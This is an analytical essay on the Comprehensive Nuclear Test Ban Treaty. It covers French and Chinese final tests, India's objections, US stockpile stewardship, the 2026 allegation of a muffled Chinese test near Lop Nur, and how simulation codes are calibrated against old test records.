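In a briefing hosted by the French association Sauvons le Climat, retired CEA staff explain that France based its strategy for future weapons on the concept of a "robust" nuclear charge and tested this concept in its last campaign. The performance of such a charge changes little when its materials or dimensions vary slightly.

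The lightest possible warhead has a primary only just strong enough to drive the secondary, so an aged part or a slight change in manufacture could make it fail. In a robust design, the primary produces more energy than the secondary needs, which probably makes the warhead somewhat heavier. Once a test explosion has confirmed the design, designers only have to calculate the effect of small departures from the tested device, rather than predict from scratch whether a warhead will work.

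A deployed warhead will always differ from the charge that was tested. Engineers must adapt an experimental charge to fit a real missile and survive the journey, and its parts change over decades in storage. France planned to check these changes by simulation, and to train and certify new physicists who had never seen a test. In effect, its last test series fixed its tested design range, meaning the designs close enough to tested ones for designers to trust them without a new test.

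France has since fielded two warheads by this route, the TNA for aircraft and the TNO for submarines. ARCEA, an association of former CEA employees, credits simulation with validating both, and CEA (2018) lists the guarantee of both among the programme's results. Van Moyland was therefore right that the series served new weapons, though perhaps not the two she had in mind. The official explanation wasn't false either, because the best way to calibrate a code for future warheads is to test something close to them.

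All of these accounts come from CEA or its former staff, and no outsider can check how a French warhead would perform. They are good evidence of how the designers planned to cope with a ban, but much weaker evidence that the plan succeeded. Ray Kidder, a retired Lawrence Livermore physicist, had reasoned similarly in 1993, when he told the Chinese that the American test record showed American warheads to be robust in this sense, with yields close to prediction in almost every case.

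### Reasons to hurry

China and France spent money and damaged their reputations to carry out their last tests. For almost three years China was the only country testing, and France broke a moratorium that it had helped to start. Governments seldom accept such losses for something they expect to get elsewhere later, so their conduct is more persuasive than speeches made to win votes in the Senate. Leaders in Beijing and Paris clearly believed that test data would become scarce after a ban and that their designers still needed more of it.

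It is harder to say whether they were right, because both governments took technical advice from laboratories that had a stake in continued testing. Wilkie wrote in 1995 that some of the arguments for testing looked like "last-ditch defences" by organisations fighting for their own survival, since a laboratory with no new weapon to design will lose its designers. Testing also had political uses. The Chinese official who wanted to show that "we can do it" was describing a demonstration, which could succeed even if the instruments recorded nothing new.

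Neither country tried to match the American archive before it stopped testing, and France gave up two explosions it had planned. According to CEA, France dismantled its Pacific test centre by 1998 and is still the only nuclear-weapon state to have given up all its test facilities. That would have been unwise if the French government had expected to miss the data.

Both states seem to have wanted enough tests to complete a few particular warheads, and to have lost interest once they had them. If so, the advantage of testing depends more on finishing the tests for the weapons a state wants than on the total number of tests. The American archive may still allow a wider choice of designs, so this doesn't refute the lock-in claim. But it does suggest that the gap between 45 tests and 1,030 matters less than its size would indicate, and that a ban most constrains a state that has barely begun testing.

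### India's refusal

India, one of the earliest supporters of a ban, was in that position in 1996. Prime Minister Nehru called for a standstill on testing in 1954, and in 1993 India co-sponsored the United Nations resolution that sought a treaty. During the first year of negotiations, its diplomats asked for a ban on explosions of any size and did not object to laboratory work. Their stance hardened after May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it without limit. To India, this meant that five states could keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely.

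The Acronym Institute reports that India submitted three papers at the start of the 1996 session. In them, India tied the test ban to a timetable for nuclear disarmament and proposed explicit wording against improvements in the quality of weapons. India also wanted to delete the word "explosion" from the central prohibition. According to Outlook India, this would have extended the ban to subcritical experiments and even computer simulation.

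Ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament on 20 June 1996 that India could not subscribe to the draft test ban treaty. She argued that a comprehensive treaty would leave no loopholes for nuclear-weapon states to keep refining their arsenals "at their test sites and in their laboratories". Because the draft banned only explosions, she called it a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty".

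She then turned to the tests held during the negotiations. She did not name China or France, but she could only have meant them. She said their governments had justified these tests as a way to complete new designs and gather data for computer simulation, which would let them "preserve and refine capabilities into the distant future". She concluded that the "technological preferences" of the nuclear-weapon states had shaped the treaty more than the needs of disarmament had.

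She also objected that some countries would go on relying on nuclear weapons while denying others that right. She said India's neighbours were continuing their weapon programmes, openly or in secret, and India would accept no limits on its capability unless other countries accepted an obligation to eliminate their nuclear weapons. She warned the delegates not to make the treaty's entry into force depend on India, but they later did.

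When India formally rejected the text that August, US ambassador Stephen Ledogar called its position "insincere" and said that India only wanted to keep its nuclear option open, according to RFE/RL (1996). India's conduct supports this charge to some extent. It tested in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium, much as China and France had finished their tests before signing. It had also begun objecting to laboratory work only after the dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

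Even if India's motives were selfish, French and American statements support much of what Ghose said. She accused the nuclear-weapon states of seeing the ban "merely as an instrument against horizontal proliferation", the spread of weapons to new states. CEA's history reproduces a July 1993 telegram in which French diplomats wrote that the sole justification for ceasing tests was to keep "threshold" countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Two years after Ghose's speech, Holum recommended the treaty to the Senate because it would keep other countries from advancing their nuclear weapons programs.

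Ghose expected the advanced states to keep improving their designs under a ban, whereas the Chinese critics and Holum expected it to freeze every state's designs, although at unequal levels. India's ambassador to the UN, Prakash Shah, repeated her view in New York at the end of August. The United Nations (1996) summarised him as saying that the treaty would not stop the nuclear powers from developing weapons or improving their quality. Supporters of the treaty denied this prediction at the time. By 2025 some American analysts were making the same point approvingly, as a reason why the United States had no need to test.

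India's proposed ban on simulation would have bound only the governments that chose to obey it. Seismic stations can detect an explosion, but other governments have no comparable way to find out which equations a laboratory is solving. Chen had recognized this difficulty in 1993. He thought a true test ban should in principle prohibit weapons laboratories' laser fusion experiments, but saw that it could not, because the same research has civilian uses and inspectors would have to work inside each other's secret laboratories.

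### Stewardship and the purpose of the treaty

Some American physicists now share India's complaint. In *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?*, Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) argue that the American stewardship programme violates the intent of the test ban, and they quote Ghose in support.

They start from the treaty's preamble, which describes the end of nuclear explosions as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". They read the ban's main purpose as slowing the advance and spread of weapons by limiting what states can learn. Stewardship now gives the United States more knowledge about nuclear explosions than testing did, so they call it a "test-ban work-around". They expect other countries to respond by building similar programmes, as Russia, China, France and Britain have, or by looking for some other way to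 reduce the disparity, and they believe the result is an arms race conducted in laboratories.

They support the claim that stewardship teaches more than detonations did by quoting a former Livermore manager, but he was talking about the study of chemical explosives, which no test ban has restricted. Their evidence that the programme's aims have changed is more convincing. Its founding strategy of 1994 included the sentence "No new weapons are being designed." In a 2018 review, the Pentagon rejected a rigid policy of "no new nuclear capabilities", and a recent plan for the programme includes defining warheads for future threats. Research and technology funding has risen from $2 billion in 2019 to a requested $4.2 billion for 2026.

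Defenders of simulation usually cite the treaty's text. CEA points out that the treaty prohibits explosions but not other work to keep weapons safe and reliable, and adds that the UN Security Council confirmed this in a 2016 resolution. The council is not impartial, since its five permanent members run the largest programmes. The textual defence also doesn't address the accusation by Prager and Córdova Carrizales, which is that the United States is breaking the spirit of the treaty rather than its letter.

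The negotiating history is a better answer to the charge. India asked for a ban that would also cover laboratory work, and the other governments refused. More than 180 states have since signed the narrower text, from which they could tell that laboratory work would continue. The wording of the preamble also supports this answer. In it, "constraining" applies to improvements, and "ending" applies only to "advanced new types of nuclear weapons". A warhead that differs only a little from tested designs is hard to describe as an advanced new type. The charge would become much stronger if simulation ever produced something radically different.

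Chen's 1993 remarks also support the treaty's defenders. He said there was a considerable distance between research and a usable weapon, and that nobody could turn laboratory fusion results into weapons without nuclear tests. He had no reason to flatter American policy. If he was right, the treaty constrains even a state with the best laboratories, although computers and lasers have improved greatly since then.

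The strongest reply is that the United States would probably not have given up both testing and stewardship, its substitute. Doubts about stewardship helped to defeat the treaty in the Senate in 1999, and without the programme the pressure to resume testing would have been greater. Prager and Córdova Carrizales accept that stewardship made it easier for the United States to agree to the treaty, and they think a return to testing would probably be worse than the present situation. They would prefer the United States to have neither, but they say little about how an American government could come to accept that.

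In practice they propose something more modest, a smaller programme that keeps weapons safe and secure but gives up a little certainty about reliability. Richard Garwin, an American physicist at the 1993 meeting, had described something similar to his Chinese hosts. He told them that a country with a small arsenal could rebuild its old designs, even if each copy lasted only ten years instead of thirty. The warheads would be just as reliable, and the designers would have little need to explore new physics. Garwin thought that replacing a faulty warhead with a new design might well make more sense for a large arsenal, so his method would suit the United States better after deep cuts than it does now.

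## The view that a test ban wears the American lead away

American opponents of the test ban mostly accept that the United States was ahead when it stopped testing in 1992, but they think its lead has shrunk since. Warheads age and engineers replace their parts, but the ban forbids exploding an altered warhead to see whether it still works. It also keeps American designers from advancing to new weapons. Russia and China have signed the same treaty, but if they test in secret at low yields, the ban limits the United States more than it limits them.

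### New needs and old warheads

Kathleen Bailey made this case to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in March 1998, straight after Holum and Keeny. She agreed with them that the treaty would stop the United States from modernising its warheads, but she called this "a bad thing, not a good thing". She argued that military needs change in ways nobody can foresee. In 1949 no one knew that cars would have airbags, and weapon designers might likewise discover a safety feature they could not add without a test. Russia might build a defence that made American warheads obsolete, or a new missile might need a lighter warhead.

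Her one example from experience weakens the argument. After the 1991 Gulf War showed a need to strike deeply buried bunkers, the United States modified a bomb to make the B61-11. It entered service in 1997, five years after the last American test. Engineers could make it without a new nuclear test because they put an existing nuclear package into a hardened case. Keeny expected minor changes of this kind to be enough. He recalled that when Congress was pressing for a moratorium, officials had "great difficulty pulling together a handful of tests" that deserved consideration.

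The argument from ageing is harder to answer. Bailey reported that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote in 1997 that American experts would have advised a nuclear test on some occasions since 1992 if there had been no moratorium. Opponents of the ban don't have to show that any warhead has failed, because each repair or substitute material makes a warhead a little less like the device that was tested, and without new tests the doubts can only add up.

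Six former defence secretaries, including James Schlesinger and Dick Cheney, wrote to Senate leaders in October 1999 that confidence in the stockpile would inevitably decline over the following decades under a test ban.

Hecker's remark shows what the laboratories would have done if allowed to test, but not that they needed to. Holum could point out that the secretaries of defence and energy had certified the stockpile as safe and reliable that February, for the second year running. President Clinton had also promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if they could no longer certify it. But the 1998 certification was little guide to the stockpile's condition in 2028, and neither side then had much evidence about the effects of three decades without testing.

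Bailey added that a loss of confidence in American weapons could spread to allies, and that Japan, Germany or Italy might then want their own. None of them has built any since, although this may have more to do with American troops and treaties than with trust in American warheads.

### The tests that the laboratories wanted

The opponents' best evidence comes from the weapons laboratories. In 1995, while the Clinton administration was deciding what kind of ban to seek, the laboratories asked it to allow small nuclear tests. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a 2012 account by Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories. Robinson said the laboratories had requested a limit somewhat below one kiloton, which would have let them check whether the first stage of a two-stage weapon "was indeed operating, successfully".

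Bailey gave senators the figure of 500 tons from a table that the three laboratories had prepared for the administration. The Defense Department had favoured the same limit in 1993.

The number comes from the physics of the primary. In most modern weapons, designers boost the primary by putting a little deuterium and tritium gas inside the fissile core. The chain reaction heats the gas until it fuses, and the neutrons from that fusion split far more of the metal. Without boosting, the primary is usually too weak to drive the secondary. According to a 1995 JASON study that Schneider quotes, a 500-ton limit would let designers study the ignition and early burning of the boost gas, a critical step towards full yield. They could therefore check the part of an old warhead that worried them most with a test far below the warhead's full yield.

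The request counts against the simplest form of the lock-in claim, because the people with the world's largest archive still thought they needed new explosions to keep their knowledge current. However, Robinson was speaking 17 years later at the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that opposed the treaty, and laboratories have an interest in continued testing. The same JASON study also concluded that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. The 500-ton tests would have added to that confidence, but the scientists did not consider them necessary for it.

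Clinton refused any such limit. Holum told the 1998 hearing that the only limit negotiators could find that treated all five nuclear powers alike was so high that the agreement would no longer be a test ban. He also thought inspectors could more easily tell whether an explosion had released any nuclear energy than whether it had released more than the equivalent of ten pounds of TNT.

### Strict observance and secret tests

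Bailey told senators that American compliance "will be certain", but she doubted that other countries would be as strict. The monitoring network's designers had aimed to detect, locate and identify unconcealed explosions of one kiloton or more, so a 500-ton test could escape it. A government could hide larger tests by decoupling, which means hanging the device in a large underground chamber. The pressure spreads over the chamber walls, and much less of the energy enters the ground than in an ordinary test, where the device sits close against the rock.

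The United States tried this in Mississippi in December 1966, in the Sterling test. An earlier, larger explosion had hollowed out a cavity in a salt dome. A 380-ton explosion inside that cavity produced a seismic signal the size expected from 5.3 tons, so the cavity had muffled the explosion by a factor of about 70.

Holum thought that few countries could manage this, which Bailey called "patently untrue". She quoted an American intelligence report's conclusion, drawn from mining and petroleum publications, that a country could dig large cavities in salt or hard rock at a small cost compared with making bomb material. The 2012 National Academies study supports each of them in part. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarises the study as finding that the factor of 70 holds only for salt and that hard rock would give 20 to 40. A tester would also have trouble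 predicting how well the muffling would work, so a government could cheat this way but would risk a much stronger signal than it planned.

Bailey's other scheme was to set off the device on a barge at sea, where nobody could tell whose it was, and learn its yield from the news. This would give designers little data beyond the yield.

In 1998 and 1999 the evidence of cheating was mostly suspicion. Bailey cited Defense Secretary Perry, who had told Congress in 1996 that Russia might have broken its moratorium. A House committee reported in 1999 that tests for new Chinese warheads "may be continuing" at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. Schneider adds more solid evidence, a declassified CIA brief from May 1999. It reported that Viktor Mikhaylov, a senior Russian atomic energy official, and others were considering very-low-yield tests and claimed that the treaty allowed them. They made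 that argument openly, and it doesn't prove that Russia carried out such tests.

The United States has not always taken a halt in testing to rule out every nuclear yield either. Holum told the senators that during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 President Eisenhower authorised nuclear tests with yields of a few pounds to fix a safety problem in some stockpiled weapons. He evidently did not think they broke his promise.

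Treaty supporters replied that undetected tests would not matter. Keeny said such tests could not produce radically new or significantly improved weapons, and that a cheating government would also have to fear defectors and intercepted messages. Holum said no test small enough to escape detection could undermine the American deterrent.

Holum's answer is probably right about deterrence, since a Russian designer's confidence in an old warhead does not threaten American submarines. But if 500-ton tests were worth asking for in 1995, they would also be useful to Russia or China, and either would narrow the American lead by running them while the United States abstained. Holum's defence of American security is therefore not enough to support the claim that the ban preserves an American lead.

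### The ability to test

Clinton promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if the stockpile failed its yearly review, but withdrawal would help only if the United States could still carry out a test. Opponents argue that this ability decays. Underground tests needed drillers, cable crews, instrument builders and people who knew how to keep radioactive gas in the ground. Most of those who did this work in 1992 have since retired, whereas a government that tests in secret keeps its crews in practice. The treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but the Arms Control Association estimates that a fully instrumented test would take three years or more to prepare.

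Bailey reminded the senators that the Soviet Union had ended the first moratorium suddenly in 1961, "leaving us flat-footed". American tests resumed within weeks, so the episode was less alarming than she made it sound. But the present moratorium has lasted 34 years, compared with less than three for the first.

A better reply is that readiness to test depends more on money than on law. The treaty does not stop the United States from paying crews, drilling shafts or setting off chemical explosives in tunnels. Weitz reports in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that the Trump administration is already speeding up preparations. Spending can shorten the delay before a test, but young engineers would still lack the experience of a real one.

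### "On an equal basis"

These arguments became central to American policy again on 30 October 2025. Shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The next day he told an interviewer, "I don't wanna be the only country that doesn't test."

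Trump did not say what the tests should be equal to. Acton pointed out that the State Department had reported only "concern" about Russian and Chinese testing in 2024. He suggested that the president could satisfy his order by testing components or flying missiles without nuclear warheads, as the United States already does. Energy Secretary Wright said much the same within days.

Three months later, officials gave a different account of what Trump had meant. On 6 February 2026, DiNanno of the State Department told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. He accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for others with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said China had used decoupling to hide the tests.

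According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, and urged the five nuclear powers to renew their commitment to a moratorium.

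The charge of a pretext has some basis. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper for the German research institute SWP, notes that the American moratorium law allows a return to testing if another state tests, so an accusation against China could serve as a legal justification. But the United States hardly needed a new one, because on a plain reading of the law, the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests had met that condition long before. The accusation is more useful for persuading Congress and allies, and it may be true even if the government has a motive for making it.

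### The event near Lop Nur

The public evidence comes mainly from a monitoring station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said on 17 February that the station had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, too weak for most people to feel. In a later speech in Geneva, which the Star Tribune reported, Yeaw called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He added that the signals indicated a single blast and did not resemble typical mining, in which crews set off many charges in quick succession.

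The treaty organisation was more careful. Its head, Robert Floyd, confirmed on the day of Yeaw's first talk that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" (CTBTO, 2026). He said the network could identify explosions of about 500 tons and above. Both events were far below that, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, published its own analysis, which Liang quotes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and so mostly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another and produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR found that compressional waves dominated the signal, as expected from an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. It could not locate the event precisely,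 and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by mid-February.

It is unclear what caused the second event. Schneider suggests there may have been two nuclear detonations. Rombach thinks the first signal came from an explosion and the second from the collapse of the cavity around it. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates place the two events almost 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out a collapsing cavity if they were exact. Coordinates for signals this weak are probably far from exact, so the distance neither refutes nor supports Rombach's explanation. One point against his explanation is that a cavity muffles an explosion best when its walls hold.

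### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with formulas fitted to explosions of known size. One that suits small explosions in hard rock, with the device packed tightly against it, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

With a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm of the yield in kilotons is 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70. The yield is then 10 to the power −1.70, or 0.02 kilotons (20 tons).

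Other estimates are lower. Rombach attributes a figure of 10 tons to the State Department, and Weitz gives about 5 tons. The choice of formula could explain most of the difference. For larger explosions, seismologists often multiply the logarithm of the yield by 0.75, which would put the yield at about 5 tons for the same magnitude.

If the explosion took place in a chamber, each figure has to be multiplied by the muffling factor:

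| Yield without muffling | Yield if muffled 20 times | Yield if muffled 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | 100 tons | 200 tons |
| 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons |
| 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons |

One weak signal is thus compatible with yields from 5 to 800 tons. All these figures assume that the event was an explosion, that the rock near Lop Nur carries waves like the rock for which seismologists fitted the formula, and that the magnitude is accurate. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would double or halve the 20-ton estimate. According to Schneider, Yeaw himself acknowledged that the United States did not know the yield from seismic data, because the muffling factor could be 20 to 40 or even more.

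Better seismology would narrow the range of possibilities but could not establish what happened. Rock responds to a sudden push in much the same way whether plutonium or chemical explosive causes it. A small explosion packed in rock can also produce a signal the same size as that of a large one in a chamber.

Rombach argues that 200 to 400 tons is too much for the chemical explosions in permitted experiments, so the event was probably nuclear. But he reaches 200 tons only by assuming that someone muffled the explosion, and the main reason to assume this is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. If nobody muffled it, 5 to 20 tons of ordinary explosive would explain the event. Large chemical explosions have also happened at test sites before. In 1993 the United States set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive in a Nevada tunnel to compare its signal with that of a nuclear test.

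Other evidence could decide the matter. Fission leaves radioactive products in the rock, and inspectors could drill for them years later, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. American officials may also have secret intelligence. Schneider says Yeaw indicated he had looked at more than the seismic signal. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw declined to tell a reporter whether such intelligence existed.

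Satellite images show years of construction at Lop Nur, including tunnels, boreholes and storage for explosives. Rombach concedes that the American and Russian sites look similar, and permitted experiments need much of the same equipment. He still thinks Germany should take the charge seriously, because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. That seems reasonable, though the public record makes a Chinese nuclear test only plausible.

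Schneider also takes the episode as a sign of how ineffective international monitoring can be. But the network noticed an event far smaller than those it can reliably identify. Liang cites a 2020 report by two specialists at a Livermore research centre, which found that records of past explosions at known test sites might make it possible to detect new ones there as small as a few tons. Monitoring is weakest at telling a nuclear explosion from something else, and muffling makes that much harder.

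### If the accusation is true

Schneider, a former Pentagon arms control official, thinks American tests would be justified if China did set off a nuclear explosion of several hundred tons. He admits that such explosions are less useful than full-scale ones, but says they are much more useful than none. They could confirm that a boosted primary works, and so help China put several advanced warheads on one missile. He cites a CNN report that American officials believe this was one purpose of the 2020 test, along with developing low-yield weapons for use closer to China.

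His remarks on low-yield weapons are the most original part of the paper. A designer can test a weapon of a few hundred tons at full yield and perhaps still escape identification, but can test only the beginning of the explosive process in a warhead of several hundred kilotons. So even if the ban holds back large new weapons, it may do little to protect an American lead in small ones.

Acton argued in November 2025 that resuming tests would hurt the United States more than it helped, even if China and Russia were cheating. He was writing three months before DiNanno's speech and had in mind explosions equivalent to a fraction of an ounce of TNT. His claim that secret tests probably would not help rivals build better weapons therefore doesn't apply to explosions of several hundred tons, which are millions of times larger. According to the 2012 study he relied on, tests between 100 tons and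 a kiloton could help a state improve its designs.

The rest of his argument still holds. Even if China tests secretly at a few hundred tons, it would learn more from full-scale explosions, and an American full-scale explosion would invite China to conduct them. Rombach took the accusation seriously and still reached the same conclusion in August 2026, after it was made.

Schneider doesn't address this. He shows why China might benefit from secret tests, then treats that as a reason for American ones. The United States could take "equal" literally and stop at a few hundred tons, which would give the laboratories roughly the experiments they wanted in 1995, but it could not make China stop there too. Such a programme would also disappoint those who want a show of strength. One supporter of testing, whom Acton quotes from the *Washington Post*, wanted to demonstrate that "we're not going to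 be intimidated" by Beijing, Moscow and Pyongyang. Acton doubts that tiny explosions would demonstrate this.

So even if Schneider is right about the facts, open testing looks like a poor way to protect the lead. But his facts would matter a good deal for the lock-in claim. Holum had promised that the ban would freeze China in place, and if China has been testing at yields of hundreds of tons, the ban has only slowed it down.

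### Talks about visits

Testing has since become a subject of diplomacy as well as accusation. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that any American tests would be underground. Yeaw said in April that the United States had sent Russia, China and the other nuclear powers detailed proposals for first steps, including on testing. Diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

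When the NNSA announced its chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September, it stated as fact that China had conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. The experiment focused on detecting such tests, which suggests that American scientists still have more to learn about the muffled signals they produce.

A week later CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had spent months discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNN also said that China had first raised the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). A fuller summary by the Shanghai news site Guancha, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), says the talks covered national laboratories and test sites. The talks were informal and had produced no agreement, and Reuters could not confirm CNN's report. On 9 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the report did not match the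 facts, according to Phoenix Television's *中美是否将互访核设施？外交部回应* (2026).

China would be changing course if it allowed visits to Lop Nur. It declined the Biden administration's invitation to visit the Nevada site, as did Russia. Yeaw says it has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near the Nevada site. In March 2026 China did show diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a nuclear plant in Chongqing, but that plant had long been retired. By early December 2026 the United States had announced no explosive test, and neither government had announced a visit to the other's test site.

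## How far simulation turns old test records into present capability

The dispute over Lop Nur is about whether China is adding to its test records. The lock-in claim also requires that the United States can still use its own. American designers now have to judge parts and materials that nobody had tried by 1992, and an old test helps only if they can use its results to calculate how the device they are assessing would perform. After more than thirty years of practice, they can evidently keep tested warheads in service this way, but it is less certain how far they can go towards new ones.

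### How an inspection becomes a letter

Stockpile stewardship follows a yearly cycle that starts with inspection. Technicians take some warheads of each type out of service, X-ray a few and dismantle others, looking for corrosion, cracks and manufacturing errors. The United States began these inspections in 1958 and chose its sample sizes so that a defect would probably turn up within two years, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

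Scientists then try to find out whether a defect matters. At Los Alamos they set off high explosive around a mock-up that has another material in place of the plutonium, and photograph the implosion from two directions with powerful X-ray machines. The pictures follow the implosion almost to the moment when a real weapon would explode. In Nevada, subcritical experiments show how real plutonium behaves under shock. Lasers at Livermore and electrical pulses at Sandia heat and squeeze small samples to conditions closer to those inside an exploding weapon.

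No experiment reproduces the whole explosion, so designers combine the results in weapon codes. A two-dimensional code can only model a device that is the same all the way round its axis, so it cannot represent a crack, which usually sits on one side of a part. The laboratories therefore spent the programme's early years writing three-dimensional codes and buying computers powerful enough to run them.

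Designers check simulation codes against old tests. They build a baseline model of the warhead version that exploded in Nevada and adjust it until it reproduces the test measurements. Then they add a crack or a replacement part to the model and see how much the calculated performance changes.

According to the National Academies, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia write to the energy secretary every year to say whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether the United States needs to resume testing. The commander of American strategic forces writes a separate letter, and the secretaries of energy and defence pass the assessments to the president. The first letters date from 1996, and none written by 2009 included a request for a test, although the directors warned in 2009 that confidence would erode without better inspection and more investment. In April 2025 Scott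 Pappano, the nominee for deputy head of NNSA, told senators that he would not advocate testing "based on the amount of data we have", according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

The directors' laboratories depend on stewardship funding, so their letters are not independent evidence. But the same laboratories had asked for small nuclear tests in 1995, and by 2009 their leaders were telling the National Research Council that they would rather spend money on modelling and permitted experiments than on hydronuclear experiments, even if those were allowed. Their view had changed, though hydronuclear experiments would have taught them much less than the 500-ton tests they once wanted.

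Inspection takes a small share of the money, and for a while the government neglected it. Its budget fell from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, then rose to $239 million for 2011. The National Research Council was "gravely concerned" because inspectors had not been supplying the data that designers would need to judge ageing. NNSA's whole weapons budget for 2024 was about $19 billion, for a stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads. Much of this pays for factories and production, so it cannot be compared directly with the $4.5 billion a year that Holum expected. The research and technology budget, with $4.2 billion requested for 2026, is closer to what it costs to keep the test data useful.

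### Reading old tests again

In 2008 a committee visited Los Alamos and Livermore to see how scientists were using the archive. The National Academy of Sciences (2009) published the committee's findings as a letter to NNSA.

Much of the raw data consists of oscilloscope traces, curves that show how strongly a sensor responded over time. To compare a simulation code with a trace, scientists now calculate the radiation the device should have given off and how the original sensors, cables and oscilloscope would have responded to it. They then lay the resulting curve over the recorded one. To do this, a scientist who was a child in 1992 has to learn exactly how the old instruments worked.

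The work has turned up errors in the reported measurements, the original analysis and the codes. Correcting some of them resolved long-standing disagreements between calculations and test results. The committee also found that Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed over how to calculate the number of fissions from the fission products in the debris, and therefore over yields. So even the yield, the most basic number in a test record, depends partly on interpretation and can still change.

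Finding the relevant tests is itself a skill. At Los Alamos, J. Mercer-Smith was cataloguing several hundred tests so that younger designers could find the "near neighbours" of a warhead. A neighbour may be a device built much like the warhead, or a quite different one that proved sensitive to something that could also affect the warhead. A large archive is a clear advantage here, because a state with only a few dozen tests may well have tested the warhead it deploys but has few other tests to show what can go wrong with small changes.

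The committee admired all this, but it spent only two and a half days at Los Alamos and sent only three members to Livermore, where staff presented their own work. It also reported that some designers' notebooks were missing and that some records were still in individual safes. Records of the early tests were the least complete, although those tests included more of the failures that help designers see where a design stops working. The laboratories had concentrated on tests related to current warheads and paid less attention to unusual designs.

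### Why a matching code can mislead

A code can match every old test of a warhead and still be wrong about a new part, because designers adjust the code to fit those tests. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2008 report, explains that the laboratories did not understand some processes in a nuclear explosion well enough to calculate them from basic physics, so they represented them with four "knobs", numbers in the code that they adjusted until its output resembled the test data. The committee thought the four knobs together represented the largest gap in the scientific understanding of nuclear explosions.

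A simulation can match an old test and still mispredict how a modified weapon will perform. Suppose a primary releases 125 units of energy and loses 25, so instruments record 100. A designer who knows only the recorded figure sets the code's energy release to 110 and its losses to 10, which also gives 100. Years later, engineers replace a part, and the new part doubles the losses. The real primary now delivers 125 − 50 = 75 units, but the code predicts 110 − 20 = 90. If the secondary needs 80 units, the designer expects the weapon to work, but it will fail.

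Testing a different device with larger losses would have shown that 110 and 10 were the wrong settings. Better instruments would also have helped, since measuring the losses separately would have exposed the mistake in the first test. An archive is therefore valuable for its variety and detail as well as its size.

Real codes can also go wrong because they divide the device into small cells and calculate what happens in each. In 2008 even the best computers could not use cells small enough for the answer to stop depending on their size. A designer may unknowingly adjust a parameter to compensate for the resulting error. A later calculation with finer cells will then match the tests less well, although it is a better calculation.

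The laboratories estimated their uncertainty mostly by varying a code's inputs and seeing how much its output changed. The committee pointed out that this assumes an imperfect code predicts the effects of changes well, which is itself in doubt. It also saw no clear way to tell how similar a new problem is to old ones, or whether the code's error will be about the same size, so designers have to judge this from experience.

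### Margin and uncertainty

Because the laboratories cannot remove all these errors, they try to keep each warhead so far from failure that the errors do not matter. In 2001 they began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They apply it to each critical stage of the explosion, and the handover from primary to secondary is the easiest to follow:

- The margin (M) is the best estimate of the primary's yield, at the low end of its normal range, minus the best estimate of the yield that the secondary needs.
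- The uncertainty (U) is the amount by which the primary's yield might fall below its estimate, plus the amount by which the secondary's need might exceed its estimate.
- The confidence ratio is M/U. At exactly 1, the uncertainty could use up the whole margin, so designers want a ratio well above 1.

The numbers in this table are invented:

| | As tested | After ageing and a changed part |
|---|---|---|
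| Estimated yield of the primary | 100 | 95 |
| Estimated yield the secondary needs | 80 | 80 |
| **Margin** | **20** | **15** |
| Uncertainty about the primary's yield | 5 | 8 |
| Uncertainty about the secondary's need | 3 | 4 |
| **Total uncertainty** | **8** | **12** |
| **Ratio** | **2.5** | **1.25** |

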